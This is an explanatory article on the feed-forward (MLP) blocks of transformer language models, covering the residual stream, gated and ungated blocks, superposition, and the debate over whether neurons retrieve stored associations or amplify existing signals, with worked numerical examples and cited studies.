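# What feed-forward (MLP) layers compute in transformer language models

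## The feed-forward block and the residual stream

A transformer language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model is a stack of layers, each with an attention block, which moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which then works on each position separately. The feed-forward block is often called a multi-layer perceptron, or MLP. Feed-forward blocks usually hold more than half of the model's parameters. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations, still disagree about what feed-forward blocks do. Some describe the block as a memory that looks up associations stored in training. Others think that much of what it does is strengthen or weaken signals that are already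 present. In both accounts, the block adds one vector to another.

### From a prompt to token scores

Take the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". A tokeniser cuts it into entries from a fixed vocabulary, which has 100,352 entries in the models of the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). The model holds one vector of d numbers for each entry, the token's embedding, and d runs to several thousand in large models. From there on the model keeps one vector for each position, and every block computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write one layer in two steps:

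h′ = h + Attn(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream entering the layer and h″ is the stream leaving it. Each block adds its output to the stream, so the stream at any depth is the embedding plus the outputs of all the blocks so far. A block can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative.

At each position, an attention block computes weights over that position and the ones before it, then uses them to form a weighted sum of vectors derived from the streams at those positions. It adds this sum to the stream at the current position, so the vector at "of" can gain information about the Colosseum.

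The feed-forward block has no access to other positions. At the word "of", it can add information about the Colosseum only by using what attention has already brought to that position.

After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary. The output matrix contains one vector u per token, and the token's score is the dot product of u with the final stream vector. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. Since the stream is a sum and the output matrix is linear, each score is also a sum, with one term for every component that wrote to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) set out this decomposition in full in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. Each term covers only a component's direct contribution to the score and leaves out the effects it has by changing the input to later blocks.

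The residual stream in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) has four parallel vectors per position, which are mixed between layers using learned weights. Each block still takes in a single d-dimensional vector and returns another, so the mathematics of one block stays the same.

### Normalisation

The block does not receive the stream as it stands. Modern models first rescale it, most often with a procedure called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries:

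x = h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the entries first. Both then multiply each entry by a learned constant. Ferrando and colleagues show that one can fold these constants into the weights of the block that follows, so the formulas can omit them.

Doubling the whole stream leaves x unchanged, so the block's output depends on the stream's proportions and not on its length. That output is added back to the stream without the same rescaling, so a write of a given size changes the proportions of a short stream more than those of a long one. A claim that a block makes a signal "stronger" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether the signal's size or its share of the stream increases.

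### The ungated block

In its older form the block has two weight matrices, with a simple nonlinear function between them:

MLP(x) = W_out φ(W_in x)

The first matrix maps the d numbers of x to a wider set of m numbers. *Toward Structural Multimodal Representations* (2026) gives m = 4d as the typical choice. The function φ acts on each of the m numbers separately, and the second matrix maps the result back to d numbers. The original transformer used ReLU as φ, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. Many later models used GELU, a smooth alternative that multiplies each number z by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The original block also had constant bias terms, which models such as Llama and OLMo omit.

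Matrix multiplication lets one rewrite the formula as a sum over the m hidden units, the neurons:

MLP(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ, where aᵢ = φ(rᵢ · x)

The vector rᵢ, row i of the first matrix, is the neuron's read vector. Its dot product with x measures how far the normalised stream points along it. The vector wᵢ, column i of the second matrix, is the neuron's write vector, and the number aᵢ is the neuron's activation. Papers also call rᵢ the key and wᵢ the value, after the interpretation of this formula as a memory. The formula is an exact identity and is not evidence for any particular interpretation. The write vectors are fixed once training ends, so the block always adds a combination of the same m vectors, and the prompt affects only how much of each it adds.

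### The gated block

Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed a version with a third matrix, so that each neuron takes two readings of the stream and multiplies them:

MLP(x) = W_out (Swish(W_gate x) ⊙ W_in x)

The sign ⊙ stands for multiplication entry by entry, and Swish(z) is z times the logistic function of z, another smooth relative of ReLU. This is the SwiGLU block. GeGLU has GELU in place of Swish and is otherwise identical. The sum over neurons survives intact, and only the activation changes:

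aᵢ = Swish(gᵢ · x) × (rᵢ · x)

The new vector gᵢ is the neuron's gate vector. When x points strongly along gᵢ, the first factor is large and the other reading passes through. The first factor is close to zero when x points strongly against gᵢ.

A ReLU neuron can only add its write vector, whereas a gated neuron can also subtract it, because its second factor may be negative. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that reversing the signs of both rᵢ and wᵢ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged. The sign of a gated neuron's write vector therefore can't be interpreted without the sign of the activation. Methods carried over from older, ungated models such as GPT-2 have to account for this.

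Shazeer tested the variants in an encoder-decoder model with 12 layers on each side, cutting the hidden width by a third to offset the extra matrix. After 524,288 training steps, the log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.679 with GELU, compared with 1.636 with SwiGLU and 1.633 with GeGLU. The gain is modest but larger than the variation he measured between shorter training runs. He offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons as poorly understood.

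### What current models use, and how much of the model it is

Gated blocks have largely replaced ungated ones. *Prox* (2026) describes SwiGLU as the most widely adopted variant and lists Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral among the models that use it. DeepSeek-V4 also uses SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma 2 models use GeGLU. Nemotron-3 is an exception, with an ungated block that uses squared ReLU as its nonlinearity. *Training nGPT* (2026) started from that design but recommended switching to SwiGLU after finding that it lowered training loss by up to 1%.

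Many of the largest models are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. The layer's output is a weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs, as *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes. Each expert's output is itself a sum over neurons, so the router's weight multiplies the activations of that expert's neurons, and neurons in unselected experts contribute nothing.

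The feed-forward blocks' share of the parameters depends on which parameters are counted. In the classic design, attention has 4d² parameters per layer, by the count in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), and a feed-forward block of width 4d has 8d², which gives the familiar figure of two-thirds. In a small model, the embedding and output matrices also hold many of the parameters. The dense model with 1.01 billion parameters in *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) has about 510 million in its SwiGLU blocks, which is half of the total, or 83% if the embedding and output matrices are excluded. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 61 layers with 385 experts each, and every expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 3,072, so the experts hold about 1.55 trillion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters, or 97%. However, only seven experts per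 layer process any one token, and they supply about 58% of the 49 billion parameters active at a time.

### An example with two neurons

Suppose the stream has three dimensions, and at the word "of" it stands at h = (2.8, 2.0, 0.4). Let the first direction stand for "the text is about the Colosseum", the second for "the name of a city comes next" and the third for "Rome". The squares of the entries average 4, so the root mean square is 2 and the block receives x = (1.4, 1.0, 0.2). The block has two ReLU neurons:

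| Neuron | Read vector | Write vector | Activation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | 1.4 | (0, 0, 2.8) |
| B | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0) | 1.0 | (0, 0.5, 0) |

The block adds (0, 0.5, 2.8), so the stream becomes (2.8, 2.5, 3.2). Neuron A detects one direction and writes a different one, while neuron B writes more of the direction it detects.

The next block also receives a normalised vector. The root mean square has risen to about 2.85, so that vector is roughly (0.98, 0.88, 1.12). Neuron B raised the "city" direction from 2.0 to 2.5 in the stream, but the next block receives 0.88 in that direction instead of 1.0, because neuron A wrote so much more in other directions. If only neuron B had written to the stream, the next block would have received 1.15.

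If B becomes a gated neuron, its reading along the "city" direction is still 1.0, but that reading is now multiplied by the Swish of a gate reading. With the gate vector (1, 0, 0), the gate reading is 1.4, which Swish turns into 1.12, so the activation is 1.12 × 1.0 = 1.12. With the gate vector (0, 0, 1), the gate reading is 0.2, which Swish turns into 0.11, so the activation is only 0.11. If the reading along the "city" direction were −1.0 and the gate were open, the neuron would subtract its write vector, pushing the stream further in the negative direction it already pointed in.

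### Why directions, and why there can be more of them than dimensions

The example gave each concept its own axis, but there is no reason to expect this in a real stream. The blocks read the stream with dot products and write to it by addition, and neither operation favours the coordinate axes over any other set of directions. The axes do matter inside the block, because φ acts on each neuron separately, so a single neuron is at least a candidate for a meaningful unit.

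This is one reason why researchers look for features, the concepts that a model represents, in directions of the stream. If a concept has a direction, a neuron can detect it with one dot product and write it with one addition. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models represent concepts this way, and the stream's length along a direction gives the strength of the concept. There is good evidence for a weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts have directions. Simple linear classifiers can read many properties off the stream, and adding a suitable vector to it can change a model's behaviour in the intended way. The strong version, that all concepts have directions, has known counterexamples, and Barez and colleagues treat the hypothesis as an approximation that holds in some settings.

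A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, and a model plausibly needs to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent the additional concepts by using directions that overlap a little. For example, three features can be represented in a plane by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −0.5. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, a reading along its own vector gives 1 and readings along the other two give −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero, so all three readings are correct. If the first two features are both present with strength 1, each reads 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, half its true strength. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at any one time. Directions can overlap much less in high-dimensional spaces than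 in the plane. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, studied superposition in small networks and linked it to the long-standing problem of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated patterns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Superposition would explain such neurons, because when there are more features than neurons, some features have to share. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in the first feed-forward block of language models are often extremely polysemantic. But finding polysemantic neurons in a model does not prove that it uses superposition. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which such neurons arose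 even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever their cause, polysemantic neurons are a practical problem, because a description based on the few inputs that excite a neuron most may miss much of what it does.

### Projection, ablation and patching

Three methods supply most of the evidence about what a neuron or block contributes.

Vocabulary projection multiplies a vector by the output matrix to see which tokens it would make more or less likely. If the example model has two tokens, "Rome" with the output vector (0, 0, 1) and "the" with (1, 0, 0), then neuron A's write vector projects to 2 for "Rome" and 0 for "the". The method takes little compute and needs no prompt, but it assumes that the vector is already in the form the output matrix takes as input. Barez and colleagues warn that vectors in the middle of the network may be organised quite differently.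 For this reason, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, ran their main tests in Llama 3.1 8B on layers 18 and 22, where the stream lies closest to the output matrix. They included an early layer only in Gemma 2 2B, which uses the same matrix for embedding and output. A gated neuron promotes the tokens with the highest projection scores when its activation is positive and suppresses them when its activation is negative.

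Projection shows what a vector would do if it went straight to the output, while ablation tests what the model depends on by removing a component, or replacing its output with zero or its average over many inputs, and measuring the change. In the example, ignoring the final normalisation, "Rome" scores 3.2 and "the" scores 2.8, a lead of 0.4. Setting neuron A's activation to zero changes the stream to (2.8, 2.5, 0.4), and "Rome" then trails by 2.4. Researchers can also ablate a single direction v of unit length by subtracting (h · v)v from the stream. Avrahamy and colleagues do the same to a neuron's weight vectors to disable one of its functions while leaving the others intact.

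Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from another run. For example, neuron A's activation on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" can replace its activation in the run on the Colosseum prompt. If the inserted value is 0.5, the third entry of the stream becomes 1.4 and "Rome" trails by 1.4. The effect is the original measurement minus the patched one, 0.4 − (−1.4) = 1.8. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, patching isolates the part of the neuron's contribution that depends on the landmark, whereas ablation to zero removes the whole contribution.

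A small effect in either test is weak evidence that a component does nothing, because other components may carry the same information or compensate for the loss. A large effect shows that the output depends on the neuron, but not how. Removing a neuron that first added the "Rome" direction to the stream can cause the same drop as removing one that enlarged a "Rome" direction already there. Distinguishing the two requires comparing what each neuron reads with what it writes.

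## Retrieval and amplification defined

Rewriting the feed-forward block as a sum over neurons makes it look like a memory of keys and values. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) point out in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* that the inventors of the transformer had already noticed this resemblance. But the same rewriting works for any network with two layers of weights, even one with random weights that has stored nothing.

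Irie and colleagues revisit a result from the 1960s that takes the rewriting further. When gradient descent trains a linear layer, each training input xₜ changes the weight matrix by the outer product of xₜ and an error signal eₜ. After T inputs,

W = W₀ + Σₜ eₜ xₜᵀ, and therefore Wx = W₀x + Σₜ (xₜ · x) eₜ

In this form the layer compares a new input with every input from its training and returns a weighted sum of stored error signals. The identity is exact, and it also applies to a layer that detects edges in images and to the projections inside an attention block. The same layer can be written as a memory in many other ways. If every trained linear layer is a memory in this sense, calling feed-forward blocks memories does not identify anything specific to them.

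The sum-over-neurons formula holds however read vectors are paired with write vectors, so a substantive claim has to concern something that could have been different, such as the pairing itself. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) kept both sets of vectors from trained models and shuffled the pairing 999 times. They then scored how much each block writes back into the directions it reads. In every training run, the real pairing scored higher than all 999 shuffles, while before training it scored no differently from them. Training therefore does relate what a neuron reads to what it writes, though what the relation is remains disputed.

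### The definitions

Take an ungated neuron with read vector r and write vector w. Gerstner and Schütze call a direction v present in the normalised stream x when x · v is well above zero. With that, three claims about a neuron can be stated:

- Retrieval: the neuron activates on one pattern and writes a different direction, which training has associated with that pattern.
- Amplification: the neuron writes more of the direction it detects, so that this direction grows relative to the rest of the stream.
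- Suppression: the neuron writes against the direction it detects, so that this direction shrinks relative to the rest.

The claim "This neuron retrieves Paris from France" is false if the neuron's output does not favour Paris over other French cities, or if the neuron activates only when Paris is already present. "This neuron amplifies Paris" is false if the neuron's activation does not depend on how much Paris the residual stream contains, or if the share of Paris does not grow.

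Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, write that a transformer block adds information without erasing any from earlier layers. A block can still suppress what an earlier layer wrote by adding its negative.

Gated neurons complicate the word "read", because they have two read vectors. When the gate reading is well above zero, the activation rises fastest along

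(r · x) g + (g · x) r

which lies in the plane of the gate vector g and the other read vector r, as *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) works out. The mix changes with the input, so a gated neuron has no single read direction that holds everywhere. Oh and colleagues deal with this by averaging the gradient of the activation over many inputs, which gives what they call an effective reader. Gerstner and Schütze instead compare w with r and with g separately. Suppose r and w both point along "the next word is *review*" and g along "a verb comes next". The neuron then strengthens *review* only where the model expects a verb. Now swap the roles, so that g and w point along *review* and r detects the expected verb. The neuron adds *review* if a verb is expected and subtracts it if the reading for "verb" is negative, so it is a strengthening neuron in some contexts and a weakening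 one in others.

### Splitting the write vector

Most real cases fall between the pure ones, which makes it useful to split w. Let r̂ be the read vector scaled to length 1. Then

w = (w · r̂) r̂ + w⊥

where the first part lies along the read direction and w⊥ is at right angles to it. By Pythagoras their squared lengths add up to the squared length of w. If c is the cosine between r and w, the part along the read direction has a fraction c² of the squared length and the part outside it has 1 − c².

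| Cosine of r and w | Squared length along r | Squared length outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0.016 (typical of random vectors, d = 4,096) | 0.02% | 99.98% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 36% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

A cosine of 0.5 between a neuron's read and write vectors is about 32 times what chance would give in 4,096 dimensions, so it is very strong evidence that training has related the two. Yet three-quarters of the write vector's squared length is perpendicular to the read vector. Gerstner and Schütze use 0.5 as their threshold for counting a neuron as strengthening or weakening, and describe it as relatively permissive. They chose the word "enrichment" over "increase" partly because the write vector is never identical to a read vector.

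Oh and colleagues tested how much the rest of the model depends on each part, which squared length does not measure. In a model with 405 million parameters, they split each write vector into a part along its effective reader and a part across it. Deleting the part along the reader in a single block raised the loss by 0.004 to 0.59 nats, while deleting a random component of the same size raised it by at most 0.01. (A nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms, and a uniform guess over 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 10.8.) Deleting the part along the reader in all blocks at once raised the loss by 21 to 22 nats. Deleting the part across the reader did no more damage than deleting an equally large random component, within the precision of the test.

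Most of the damage in the first experiment came from losing one shared damping adjustment per block, rather than from neurons no longer strengthening or weakening thousands of separate concepts. The neurons of a block have readers that share a common direction. When Oh and colleagues removed only that direction from the write vectors, one block at a time, the increases in loss summed to about 6 nats. Removing the rest of the parallel part, which is specific to each neuron, increased the loss by under 0.4 nats. That was still about five times the increase from its random comparison, so the neuron-specific part matters, but far less than the first experiment suggests.

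### Growth relative to the rest of the stream

Amplification is defined relative to the rest of the stream because normalisation cancels any growth that all directions share. If absolute growth counted, a block that added half of the current stream back to the stream would amplify every direction, even though later blocks would receive the same normalised input.

The relevant quantity is the share of a direction v, (h · v) / |h|, where v has length 1. If h · v is positive, a small write Δ raises the share when

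(Δ · v) / (h · v) > (Δ · h) / |h|²

The left side is the stream's proportional growth along v, and the right side is the proportional growth of its length. In the Colosseum example, the block fails this test for "city" because the stream grew by 25% along that direction while its length grew by about 42%.

A share can also rise even if no neuron writes along v. If the stream is (3, 4) and v is the first axis, v has a share of 0.6. A neuron that writes (0, −2) changes the stream to (3, 2) and raises that share to 0.83. Suppressing one direction therefore raises the shares of the others, so a claim that a direction was amplified should specify what it grew relative to. The final scores are also computed after a normalisation, so the same holds for tokens.

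Normalisation also limits how a neuron can respond. Moving the stream further in its current direction doesn't change any neuron's reading, so a neuron is sensitive to changes in the stream only through the part of its read vector perpendicular to the current stream. For example, if the stream consisted only of v, adding more v could not raise the activation of a neuron that reads v.

### Trying the definitions on constructed cases

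The simplest case is Gerstner and Schütze's running example, a neuron that reads *review* and writes *review*. If the stream has a length of 2 along *review* and the neuron adds 1, that component grows by half, which is amplification as long as the stream as a whole grows by a smaller proportion. If *review* is absent, the neuron adds nothing. Reversing the write vector turns the neuron into a suppressor.

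A neuron that reads "France" and writes "Paris" is a model case of retrieval if the two directions are orthogonal, but directions for related concepts need not be. If the France and Paris directions have a cosine of 0.6, a neuron that reads and writes exactly those directions has the same cosine between its input and output weights, and a threshold of 0.5 classifies it as strengthening. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge this problem with the example of Ireland and Dublin. The remedy is to identify the Paris direction independently of the neuron, for instance from the output matrix, and then check whether the component of w orthogonal to the France direction favours Paris over Lyon or Marseille.

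The cosine can also mislead in the other direction, because a neuron can strengthen a concept even when its read and write vectors are at right angles. Suppose a concept u lies along (1, 1), and a neuron reads (1, 0) and writes (0, 1). Each of the neuron's vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with u. When u is present with strength 1, the neuron reads 0.71 and writes 0.71 along the second axis, which adds 0.5 along u. Gerstner and Schütze use this geometry to explain how the two read vectors of a gated neuron can check for the same concept in different ways, and it can apply equally to a read vector and a write vector.

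Some neurons might both amplify and retrieve. Suppose again that the France and Paris directions are at right angles, and that w is 0.8 of the first plus 0.6 of the second. Its cosine with France is 0.8, and the neuron both amplifies "France" and retrieves "Paris". Which of these explains the model's answer depends on what later blocks use. If no later block uses the France component, then that 64% of w's squared length has no effect on the answer, and the remaining 36% supplies "Paris".

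Polysemantic neurons are harder to classify because their read vectors combine several patterns. Avrahamy and colleagues separated the gate vector of one neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B into components that included time expressions, negation and code for graphical interfaces. As a hypothetical example, a neuron could read "France" and "interface code" in equal parts and write "Paris" and "interface code" in equal parts, with all three directions at right angles. The cosine between its read and write vectors would be 0.5. On a text about France it would retrieve Paris, and on interface code it would amplify what is already there, but in both cases it would also write the other, irrelevant direction. The cosine describes neither behaviour. For such a neuron, "retrieval" and "amplification" describe its response to a particular pattern, so one has to test each pattern separately.

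Finding a direction in the stream before a block is not enough to establish that the block amplifies it. Suppose attention has already written a small Paris component, 0.3, to the current position, perhaps because the city appears earlier in the text. A neuron that reads only France then adds 2, raising the component to 2.3. This is retrieval, because the neuron would have written nearly the same amount without the 0.3, even though comparing the stream before and after would suggest amplification. One can check by subtracting the Paris component from the stream just before the block and running the block again. If the neuron still writes Paris, it is retrieving it, and if the write disappears, the neuron was responding to the Paris component already there.

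The last case involves two neurons that strengthen a direction together although neither does so alone. Let the stream have a length of 3 along v and 4 along something unrelated, which gives v a share of 0.6. Both neurons detect v. One adds 1 along v and 4 along a third direction p, and the other adds 1 along v and −4 along p:

| Active neurons | Along v | Unrelated | Along p | Share of v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
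| None | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0.60 |
| First only | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0.58 |
| Second only | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0.58 |
| Both | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0.78 |

Each neuron's read and write vectors have a cosine of only 0.24, so a survey of single neurons would classify both neurons as writing something new. One could detect the effect by treating the pair as a unit. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026) defines what a group of neurons reads as the weighted sum of its read vectors, and what it writes as the weighted sum of its write vectors. With equal weights, the pair reads v and writes v, so the cosine is 1. In a real model, it is hard to know which neurons to group.

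### Neuron, block and network

The claims so far have mostly been about single neurons. Researchers also make them about whole blocks and whole models, and a claim can be true at one level and false at another.

For a block, the natural question is what happens to its output along v if the stream contains slightly more v. Leaving normalisation aside, the answer for an ungated block is

gain(v) = Σᵢ φ′(rᵢ · x) (rᵢ · v)(wᵢ · v)

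where φ′ is the slope of the nonlinearity. A positive gain means that more v in the stream leads the block to write more v, and a negative gain means that the block pushes back. All neurons that read and write some v contribute, whether or not v is the main thing any of them detects.

Neurons that each retrieve can therefore amplify together when their associations run both ways. Suppose one neuron reads France and writes Paris, and another reads Paris and writes France, all with strength 1 and with the two directions at right angles. Each neuron retrieves, but the gain along the combined direction "France and Paris" is 1, so together they amplify it. In the middle layers of Oh and colleagues' model, only about a third of the block's tendency to write back into what it reads came from neurons' own read and write vectors. The rest came from pairs of neurons that read each other's writes, though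 the overall effect in those layers was mostly to weaken directions.

*More Than Memory* (2026) uses another block-level definition. It multiplies the output of a layer's feed-forward block by a factor between 0 and 2 and measures how well the model retrieves information from a long context. The layer is an amplifier if retrieval improves as the factor increases, a suppressor if it worsens, and calibrated if it does not change consistently in one direction. This is a useful measure of whether a block helps or harms a task, but it does not show whether the block retrieves the right answer or amplifies one already present, since a block that introduced the answer from nothing would also count as an amplifier.

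A neuron can suppress the direction it reads and still raise the network's score for the correct token. Oh and colleagues took the 16 neurons per block with the strongest coupling between reading and writing, picked those that write against what they read, and removed them one at a time, letting the outputs of all later blocks change. Of the 243 such neurons in OLMo-1B, there was clear evidence that 85 raised the score of the token that actually came next and that 15 lowered it. In their own model of 405 million parameters, the corresponding numbers were 40 and 68 out of 381.

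In some cases, it is easy to show that a network as a whole retrieves a fact. The prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" does not contain the word "Rome", so a model that completes it correctly must have the association somewhere in its weights. This does not show that most feed-forward neurons retrieve, because an attention head or a handful of neurons could introduce a weak Rome direction and hundreds of other neurons could enlarge it. Barez and colleagues write that feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge, but this can be true with quite different proportions of neurons that retrieve and neurons that amplify.

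### Do models recall features?

Philosophers have used the retrieval reading to explain what neural networks do in general. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a strong "cat" feature that leads a feed-forward block to recall "mammal" and "furriness". In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) generalises this as "feature recall", in which an active input feature scales a stored weight vector, activating the associated features. He contrasts it with feature combination, the older picture in which a network detects edges and assembles them into textures, then objects. One feed-forward block can do both. In his idealised example, the read side combines "Michael" and "Jordan" into a single feature for the basketball player, and the write side recalls his sport and team.

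His main argument is that combination cannot explain rich outputs from poor inputs. A chatbot's biography of Michael Jordan contains a great deal that was not in the prompt. The obvious objection, which Beckmann raises himself, is that the distinction may exist only in the eye of the beholder. One can compute a matrix product as a set of dot products, each combining many inputs into one output, or as a weighted sum of stored vectors, each recalled by one input, and the numbers are the same. He offers two responses. One is to accept that recall and combination are interpretive lenses, of which one or the other is more illuminating in a given case. The more ambitious one is to find a property of trained weights that separates them, and he proposes a connectivity ratio for each output feature k:

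CRₖ = maxᵢ |wᵢₖ| / Σᵢ |wᵢₖ|

Here wᵢₖ is the weight from input feature i to output feature k. A ratio near 1 means one input dominates, which suggests recall, and a ratio near 0 suggests combination. He intends the ratio for features already extracted by a method such as a transcoder, because single neurons mix several features. Whether real models show two separate clusters of ratios is an open empirical question.

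The proposal turns a verbal dispute into a measurement, but the measurement has two flaws. An output feature with one weight of 1 and 999 weights of 0.01 has a ratio of only 0.09, even though the large weight may account for nearly all of the feature's activation on a typical input, where few input features are active. Beckmann suggests a variant that scales weights by the actual activations, which would help. The more serious problem here is that a connection from *review* to *review* scores as high as one from France to Paris, so the ratio can separate recall from combination but not from amplification. Separating recall from amplification also requires that the output feature differ from the input feature.

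That requirement is hardest to apply to conceptual associations. Beckmann prefers "feature recall" to "factual recall" partly because some associations are matters of meaning, as when "bachelor" activates "unmarried". But if a model's direction for "bachelor" already has a large component along "unmarried", writing "unmarried" enlarges that component. It is unclear what, if anything, would make this retrieval rather than amplification. Contingent facts, such as the Colosseum's location in Rome, make better tests because they are not part of the concept itself.

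The choice also affects a suggestion Beckmann makes about belief. Philosophers distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are active in someone's current thinking, from dispositional beliefs, which a person holds even while asleep. Beckmann proposes that associations stored in weights might be a model's dispositional beliefs. This works for a neuron that writes Paris in response to France. But a neuron that amplifies a Paris signal already present stores a sensitivity to Paris and no information about which country the city belongs to, so it would be the wrong place to look for a belief connecting Paris to France.

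### What would favour each reading

Take a neuron that seems to help a model answer "Paris" to questions about France. Four kinds of observation bear on how it does so:

| Observation | Favours retrieval | Favours amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Write direction | The part of w outside the read direction favours Paris over Lyon or Rome | Most of w lies along the read direction, and the part outside has no clear content |
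| Selectivity | The neuron activates on France and not on Italy or Spain | The neuron activates wherever Paris is present, whatever brought it there |
| Response to input strength | The write grows with France and survives when one removes Paris from the stream | The write grows with Paris and disappears when one removes Paris from the stream |
| Effect of removal | Paris is absent before the neuron acts, and without the neuron it stays absent | Paris is present before the neuron acts, and without the neuron it remains but has a smaller share |

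For suppression, the entries on amplification apply with the sign of the write reversed.

The third row depends on varying the two directions separately. A ReLU neuron's activation rises in proportion to its reading under either account, so a smooth response alone isn't evidence for one over the other. The last row is the easiest to misread, because other neurons may supply Paris when this one is deleted, which would make a retrieving neuron look like an amplifier. Deleting only the part of w along the read direction, and then only the part outside it, gives a clearer result than deleting the whole neuron. If the model stops preferring Paris over Lyon when only the outside part is deleted, that part of the write vector held the association, even if the neuron's cosine is 0.8.

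## Neurons as pairs of input pattern and output tokens

The best-known version of the retrieval reading treats each neuron as one entry in a memory. The read vector matches a kind of text, and the write vector stores the tokens that tend to come next. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neuron that activates on text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and whose write vector raises the score of "while". Work on "knowledge neurons" and on editing facts in a model's weights later built on this idea.

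The comparison is with an earlier design called a neural memory, which holds m pairs of keys kᵢ and values vᵢ and returns a weighted average of the values:

memory(x) = Σᵢ pᵢ vᵢ, where p = softmax(x · k₁, …, x · k_m)

A feed-forward block uses the nonlinearity φ where the memory uses a softmax. Softmax weights always sum to 1, so a better match for one key lowers the weights of the others. In a feed-forward block, one neuron's activation doesn't reduce the others, so any number of neurons can contribute strongly to the output at once.

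Geva and colleagues drew two testable claims from the comparison: that each read vector responds to a recognisable pattern in the text so far, and that the matching write vector gives the distribution of tokens that follow this pattern.

### The texts that activate a neuron most

They tested both claims on a 16-layer model with 247 million parameters, trained on WikiText-103, a collection of over 100 million tokens from Wikipedia. Each layer has 4,096 ungated ReLU neurons. They drew 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in all, and computed their activations on every prefix of every sentence in the training data (the prefixes of "I love dogs" are "I", "I love" and "I love dogs"). For each neuron, they kept the 25 prefixes with the highest activations. A graduate student in language processing then looked for patterns shared by at least three of the 25 and labelled each one as shallow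 (a repeated word or phrase) or semantic (a topic).

The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. A neuron in layer 1 activated most on prefixes ending in "substitutes", while one in layer 16 activated most on prefixes about television shows, which shared no particular word. For a neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 prefixes end in "press", some about pressing a button and others about journalists. The annotator also noted a semantic pattern, the news media, in four prefixes.

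Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common in layers 10 to 16. As a check, the researchers took 1,600 random neurons and deleted the first, the last or a random token from the prefixes that activated them most. Deleting the last token affected activation more than deleting the first, but this effect was smaller in the upper layers, as one would expect if those neurons depend less on the final word.

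### How often the write vector predicts the next token

To test the second claim, the researchers projected every write vector onto the vocabulary and took the top token. They then found the training prefix that activated the neuron most and checked whether the token that followed it was the same. The two tokens almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. The match rate rose from layer 11 onwards but never exceeded 3.5%.

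The 3.5% is far above the 0.0004% that a random choice from the vocabulary would give. Geva and colleagues inferred that upper-layer neurons often store information on how to predict the next token directly from the input pattern. They suggested that write vectors in the lower layers may not be in the same space as the output matrix, in which case projecting them through that matrix would give misleading results.

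A random token is too easy a baseline. The word "the" makes up about one in twenty words of English text, so a write vector whose top token is "the" would match about 5% of the time, whatever pattern its neuron detects. Shuffling the pairs of read and write vectors, as Oh and colleagues later did for a different measure, would have controlled for this. But the test is also strict, because a neuron that responds to television shows has no single correct next token. The researchers also picked out the 100 write vectors with the most confident projections, 97 of them from layers 11 to 16. For 46 of these, the top token was the next token in at least one of the neuron's 50 strongest prefixes. In one of the best cases, a neuron in layer 15 promotes "part", which is the next token in 92% of its strongest prefixes, such as one ending in "owing in large". In one of the weakest, a neuron promotes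 "jail", which is the next token in 4% of its strongest prefixes.

Even a perfect match would not distinguish retrieval from amplification. Suppose earlier layers have already written "part" to the stream by layer 15. If a neuron detects this prediction and writes more of "part", its strongest prefixes would also continue with "part", and it would score as well as a neuron that detects "in large". The timing is compatible with amplification, since agreement starts to rise at layer 11, and from layer 10 the stream's own top token increasingly often equals the model's final prediction.

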